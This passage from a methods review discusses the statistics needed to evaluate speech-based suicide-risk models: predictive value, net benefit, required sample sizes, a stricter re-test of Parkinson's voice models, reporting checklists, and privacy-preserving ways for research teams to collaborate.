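The model is equally good in every row. At 5% prevalence, its specificity would have to rise to about 96% for half of the people it flags to be at risk.

Sensitivity and specificity can also depend on who is tested. Suppose the specificity is 80% among people without depression but only 60% among depressed people who are not suicidal. If depressed people make up 30% of those not at risk, the overall specificity is 74%, and the positive predictive value at 5% prevalence falls from 17% to 14%. A study with only healthy volunteers as the comparison group would not detect this drop in specificity.

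A model with a value of 17% may still be useful. Flagged people would be at risk more than three times as often as people in general, which could help a service decide whom to interview first. Statisticians judge whether that is worthwhile using a measure called net benefit. It subtracts false flags, weighted by how much harm the service thinks they do, from correct ones.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 people are at risk, and the model correctly flags 40 of them and wrongly flags 190 others. If a service would accept nine unnecessary interviews to find one at-risk person, the model's net benefit is 40 − 190/9, or about 19. Interviewing everyone has a net benefit of 50 − 950/9, or about −56, so using the model is better. If the service would accept 99 unnecessary interviews, the net benefit is about 38 with the model and about 40 with interviewing everyone, so interviewing everyone is better than using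 this model to decide whom to interview.

### How many people to test

The precision of a sensitivity figure depends only on how many at-risk people the team tests. To estimate an expected share p to within a margin d, a team needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 at-risk people.

| Margin around a sensitivity of 80% | At-risk people needed | People to screen if 20% are at risk | People to screen if 5% are at risk |
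|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 310 | 1,240 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 1,230 | 4,920 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 3,415 | 13,660 |

The last two columns are averages, so about half of all samples of 4,920 people would contain fewer than 246 at-risk people. A team that wanted to be 95% sure of finding at least 246 would have to screen about 5,450. In the smartphone study, Lyu's team confirmed suicidal thoughts in 48 of 715 students. At that rate, a team would have to screen about 3,700 students to find 246.

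The team could interview 4,920 people, record only the 246 at-risk people and a random 246 of the others, and calculate the positive predictive value from the known prevalence. The random sample has to come from everyone not at risk, including doubtful cases. This saves recordings but not interviews, and it makes the positive predictive value less certain. If the true specificity is 75% instead of 80%, the value falls from 17% to 14%, and if it is 85%, the value rises to 22%.

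Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, say that an external validation should also measure calibration. A model that gives each person a probability is well calibrated if, for instance, 20% of the people given a 20% risk turn out to have the outcome. They simulated 100 validation studies of a covid-19 model, each with 100 patients, and assumed that the model was perfectly calibrated. Even so, among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the studies.

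Older rules of thumb ask for at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues instead calculate how many people a team needs to measure each of four things precisely, and take the largest number. For the covid-19 model, where 43% of patients had the outcome, the results were:

- 423 people for the ratio of observed to expected cases
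- 949 for the calibration slope, which shows whether the predicted risks are too extreme or too cautious
- 347 for the AUC
- 407 for net benefit, at the more demanding of two risk thresholds

The team would therefore need 949 people, of whom about 408 would have the outcome.

By the same AUC formula, measuring a speech model's AUC of about 0.75 to within 0.05 takes about 364 people when half are at risk. At 5% prevalence it takes about 1,900, including 95 at-risk people. Sensitivity needs 4,920, so a team that reports only an AUC can use a smaller sample. A team whose model gives probabilities needs a larger one, because checking the ratio of observed to expected cases to within about 10% takes about 7,300 people at 5% prevalence.

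### How many people to train on

A common rule for developing a model is to have at least 10 people with the outcome for each candidate predictor. Riley and colleagues consider this too simple, because the number also depends on how common the outcome is and how well the model can predict it. They propose four criteria, and again the largest result decides:

1. The team should be able to estimate the overall share of people with the outcome to within 5 points. This takes 385 people if the share is half.
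2. The average error in the predicted probabilities should be small. With 10 candidate predictors and an outcome in 30% of people, an average error of 5 points takes 461 people.
3. The model should overfit only slightly, so that its predictions need to shrink towards the average by no more than 10%.
4. The model should fit the training data only slightly better than it would fit new data.

The third criterion is often the most demanding. An overfitted model gives probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1, and the fewer people and the more candidate features a team has, the more the predictions have to shrink. The number of people needed is

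n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

where p is the number of candidate features and S is 0.9 for a shrinkage of 10%. R² describes how much of the variation in outcomes the model explains. For yes-or-no outcomes, this version of R² cannot reach 1. Its maximum is 0.75 when half the people have the outcome and 0.33 when 5% do.

Riley and colleagues give an example for pre-eclampsia, which affects about 5% of pregnancies. If a model with 30 candidate predictors explains 15% of the possible variation, R² is 0.05 and the formula gives a sample size of 5,249 people, 263 of them with pre-eclampsia. With 20 candidate predictors, it gives 3,500. A suicide study with the same prevalence, number of candidate predictors and strength of prediction would need the same sample size.

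Most speech studies recruit more evenly sized groups, which reduces the required sample size. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a paper on complications after ovarian cancer surgery, applied the criteria to 25 candidate predictors and an outcome that half of patients have. It gives a required sample size of 1,737 people for an expected AUC of 0.7 and 731 for 0.8. The sample size required by the third criterion rises in proportion to the number of candidate predictors, so these figures can be scaled to the feature sets of speech studies.

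| Candidate features | People needed if the AUC is 0.7 | People needed if the AUC is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,100 | 470 |
| 25 | 1,737 | 731 |
| 88 | 6,100 | 2,600 |
| 570 | 39,600 | 16,700 |

Candidate features include every feature a team considered, even those it discarded. Lyu's team kept 16 features in each round but chose them from 570, so the last row applies to its study. By the third criterion alone, 96 students would be enough for one candidate feature at an AUC of 0.7 and three at 0.8.

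These numbers apply to ordinary regression models. Some newer methods shrink predictions automatically and can handle datasets with more features than people, but Riley and colleagues warn that small samples give poor estimates of how much to shrink. They also cite simulations in which machine learning methods needed more than 10 times as many people with the outcome per predictor as logistic regression. The most practical way to reduce the number of participants needed is to start with fewer features, chosen from earlier research. Averaging or combining related features also helps, if the team chooses the combinations without checking which features separate the groups.

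Large feature sets are manageable where records already exist. *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk* plans a pregnancy model with 118 coefficients, calculates that it needs 12,196 deliveries, and has 13,360. The speech studies of suicide risk described so far are all much smaller.

The reliability of a reported figure depends more on the size of the test group than on the size of the training group. If a model is trained on too few people, a fair test can still show how weak it is.

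### Stricter tests of Parkinson's models

Research on Parkinson's disease shows how far a published accuracy figure can fall when someone repeats the work under stricter conditions. In *Has machine learning over-promised in healthcare?*, Ge, Lueck and colleagues (2023) rebuilt three published models that recognise the disease from a sustained vowel. The original papers reported accuracies of 94% to 99%, all on a popular dataset of 195 recordings from 31 people. Ge's team also tested the models on mPower, a much larger collection of smartphone recordings.

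The team made three corrections: it split the data by participant, then discarded recordings until both groups had the same number, and finally matched people with and without the disease by age and sex. The table gives the range across the three models under cross-validation.

| Corrections | 31 people: accuracy | 31 people: AUC | mPower: accuracy | mPower: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92–96% | 0.95–0.98 | 72–75% | 0.78–0.81 |
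| Participant-level split | 74–77% | 0.66–0.67 | 66–70% | 0.68–0.74 |
| Also equal groups | 62–69% | 0.67–0.71 | 63–67% | 0.68–0.73 |
| Also matched by age and sex | 62–68% | 0.68–0.70 | 53–55% | 0.55–0.57 |

In the small dataset, correcting the split caused nearly all of the drop in performance. After that correction, the models were no more accurate than a rule that labels everyone as having Parkinson's, which would be right about 75% of the time because about 75% of the recordings came from people with the disease. Making the groups equal in size lowered accuracy further but left the AUC about the same, which suggests that it removed the scoring advantage from unequal groups without making the models any worse.

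Matching by age and sex mattered most in mPower. Its recordings came from people with Parkinson's who were 64 years old on average and people without it who were 41, so a model could do well by detecting age. mPower was the larger dataset but had the worse confounder, and more recordings of the same kind would not have corrected it. Matching also reduced the training data, but this explains little of the fall in accuracy, because discarding as many recordings at random lowered accuracy by only about 5 points in the small dataset and 1 point in mPower.

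Ge and colleagues then combined the datasets and set aside 100 people, 10 of them with Parkinson's, to imitate a more realistic population. Models trained without the corrections were right 43% to 46% of the time, and models trained with them 52% to 59%. Labelling everyone healthy would have been right 90% of the time. The AUC hardly changed, from 0.67–0.70 without the corrections to 0.64–0.70 with them, so the corrected models probably just mislabelled fewer healthy people after training on equal groups. The team takes the higher accuracy as a sign that these models had learned more about the disease, but acknowledges that the other measures did not show the improvement.

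Suicide researchers could repeat the first part of this exercise without recruiting anyone. They would need the original recordings or features, an identity code for each speaker, and basic information such as age, sex and medication.

### What the checklists ask

Two recent checklists cover much of this. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting prediction studies, authors should explain how they arrived at the number of participants, separately for developing and evaluating the model, and justify that the number was sufficient. They should also describe any differences between the development and evaluation data, and how they divided the data, which readers need to know to spot leakage. The guideline makes weak studies easier to recognise, but a team could follow it fully and still test its model on 12 people from one clinic.

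*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps reviewers judge how well a team carried out a study. It replaces the 20 questions of the earlier PROBAST with 16 about developing a model and 18 about evaluating it. Both sets include questions on whether the sample size was reasonable and whether the exclusions left a representative group. A reviewer could well answer no to the question about exclusions for the Australian helpline study, because it left out callers at moderate risk.

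The evaluation part also includes a check for evidence that the team avoided leakage between training and test data. If the team used cross-validation or another form of resampling, it should have repeated every development step, including feature selection, in each round. If the team added artificial at-risk examples to balance the groups, it should have tested the model on data without them.

External validation is desirable under PROBAST+AI but not always essential. A reviewer may rate a study at high risk of bias for lacking an external test, then change the rating to low if the team developed the model on a large dataset, validated it internally and did well in the other areas. A study of 60 people would not qualify for this exception. Moons and colleagues also distinguish bias from imprecision, since a small test can be unbiased but imprecise.

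Many researchers have not followed earlier versions of this advice. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* cites a review in which 67% of studies were at high risk of bias because their samples were too small.

### Whether studies of this size are feasible

People at risk of suicide are hard to recruit. Some are too unwell to take part, and others do not disclose their thoughts. A team that screens 4,920 people must also be ready to help the roughly 246 it finds to be at risk. A clinic that sees 30 suitable patients a year would need about eight years to record that many.

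A small study with about 32 people in each group has an 80% chance of distinguishing an AUC of 0.7 from guessing. That is enough to decide whether a larger study is worthwhile, but its accuracy figure would not be a reliable estimate for a helpline or hospital. Some settings allow larger samples. The school programme in Yunfu recorded 631 at-risk pupils for one paper, and a model developed elsewhere could be tested on all of them, which would give its sensitivity to within about 3 percentage points.

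Several clinics can also share the work, but people from the same clinic tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information. The design effect for repeated recordings applies here too, with clinics in place of speakers. If the intraclass correlation between a clinic's at-risk patients is 0.02, a team would need about 475 of them from ten clinics, or about 300 from 25 clinics, to match the precision of 246 independent people. Adding clinics is therefore more useful than recruiting more people at each one.

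Models already trained on large speech collections need fewer participants for further training, but just as many for testing. The Yunfu teams got better results from such models than from standard acoustic features, and with about a thousand pupils they could not have trained a large speech model from scratch. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* makes the general point that a model's complexity doesn't affect how large a validation study must be, because the model is no longer being trained at that stage. With 20 at-risk people, a sensitivity of 80% is uncertain by about 18 points either way, whether the team used a simple regression or a huge neural network.

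Pretrained models may even need stricter tests. The depression experiment with speaker overlap showed that a large speech model can be very good at recognising people. If a model was trained on web audio, its training data may also include some of the public recordings that a study later uses for testing.

### Sharing recordings that identify people

Privacy may be the most serious obstacle to larger studies. A voice can identify the speaker even when names are removed, and people who talk about suicidal thoughts often mention relatives, places and events. A leaked recording could do a participant lasting harm. Teams can still work together in several ways, each with its own drawbacks.

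Teams can pool their recordings in a secure database with restricted access. This gives researchers the most freedom, but it does not guarantee a representative sample. A model may also succeed by recognising the source of a recording, as in the example of the two hospitals. Teams also have to check whether the same people appear in more than one dataset, and whether each source defined risk in the same way. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes that the effective sample size for a yes-or-no outcome is the size of the smaller group. A pool of 5,000 people with 60 at risk therefore has an effective sample size of 60, which is still small.

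Sharing acoustic features without the recordings is safer, but the features can still identify people. In the Parkinson's experiment with shuffled diagnoses, a model recognised speakers from their features well enough to reach an AUC of 0.95. Sharing only features also prevents other teams from checking how the original team cleaned the recordings or trying a different kind of model.

Voice conversion, which the organisers of the SpeechWellness Challenge used, changes a recording so that the speaker sounds like someone else. It may also remove signs of suicide risk. If a program flattened or shifted pitch, it would affect six of the ten features that Lyu's team ranked highest. A team can measure how well conversion hides identity and how much it affects risk prediction by running a speaker recognition program and its own risk model on recordings of the same people before and after conversion.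 Conversion leaves identifying words in the recording, so the team has to remove those separately or use only reading tasks.

External validation is often simplest if the developers give a hospital the frozen model, the cut-off and the software that prepares the recordings. The hospital runs the model on its own patients' recordings and returns only the number of correct and incorrect classifications in each group, with the AUC and its confidence interval. The recordings stay at the hospital, and the developers cannot adjust the model to individual test patients. If 25 hospitals each tested a dozen at-risk patients, they would provide about the 300 needed, and the results would also show how much accuracy varies between hospitals.

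The hospitals would have to agree on how to assess risk and whom to include, and someone at each would have to check that the software ran correctly. Each hospital should also return results only once, as with any locked test group.

Training can work in a similar way through federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends the changed settings to a central computer, which averages them before the next round. This gives the model more voices to learn from, but the settings can reveal something about the people recorded, and the hospitals have to cooperate over many rounds. The model still needs an external test at hospitals that took no part in the training.
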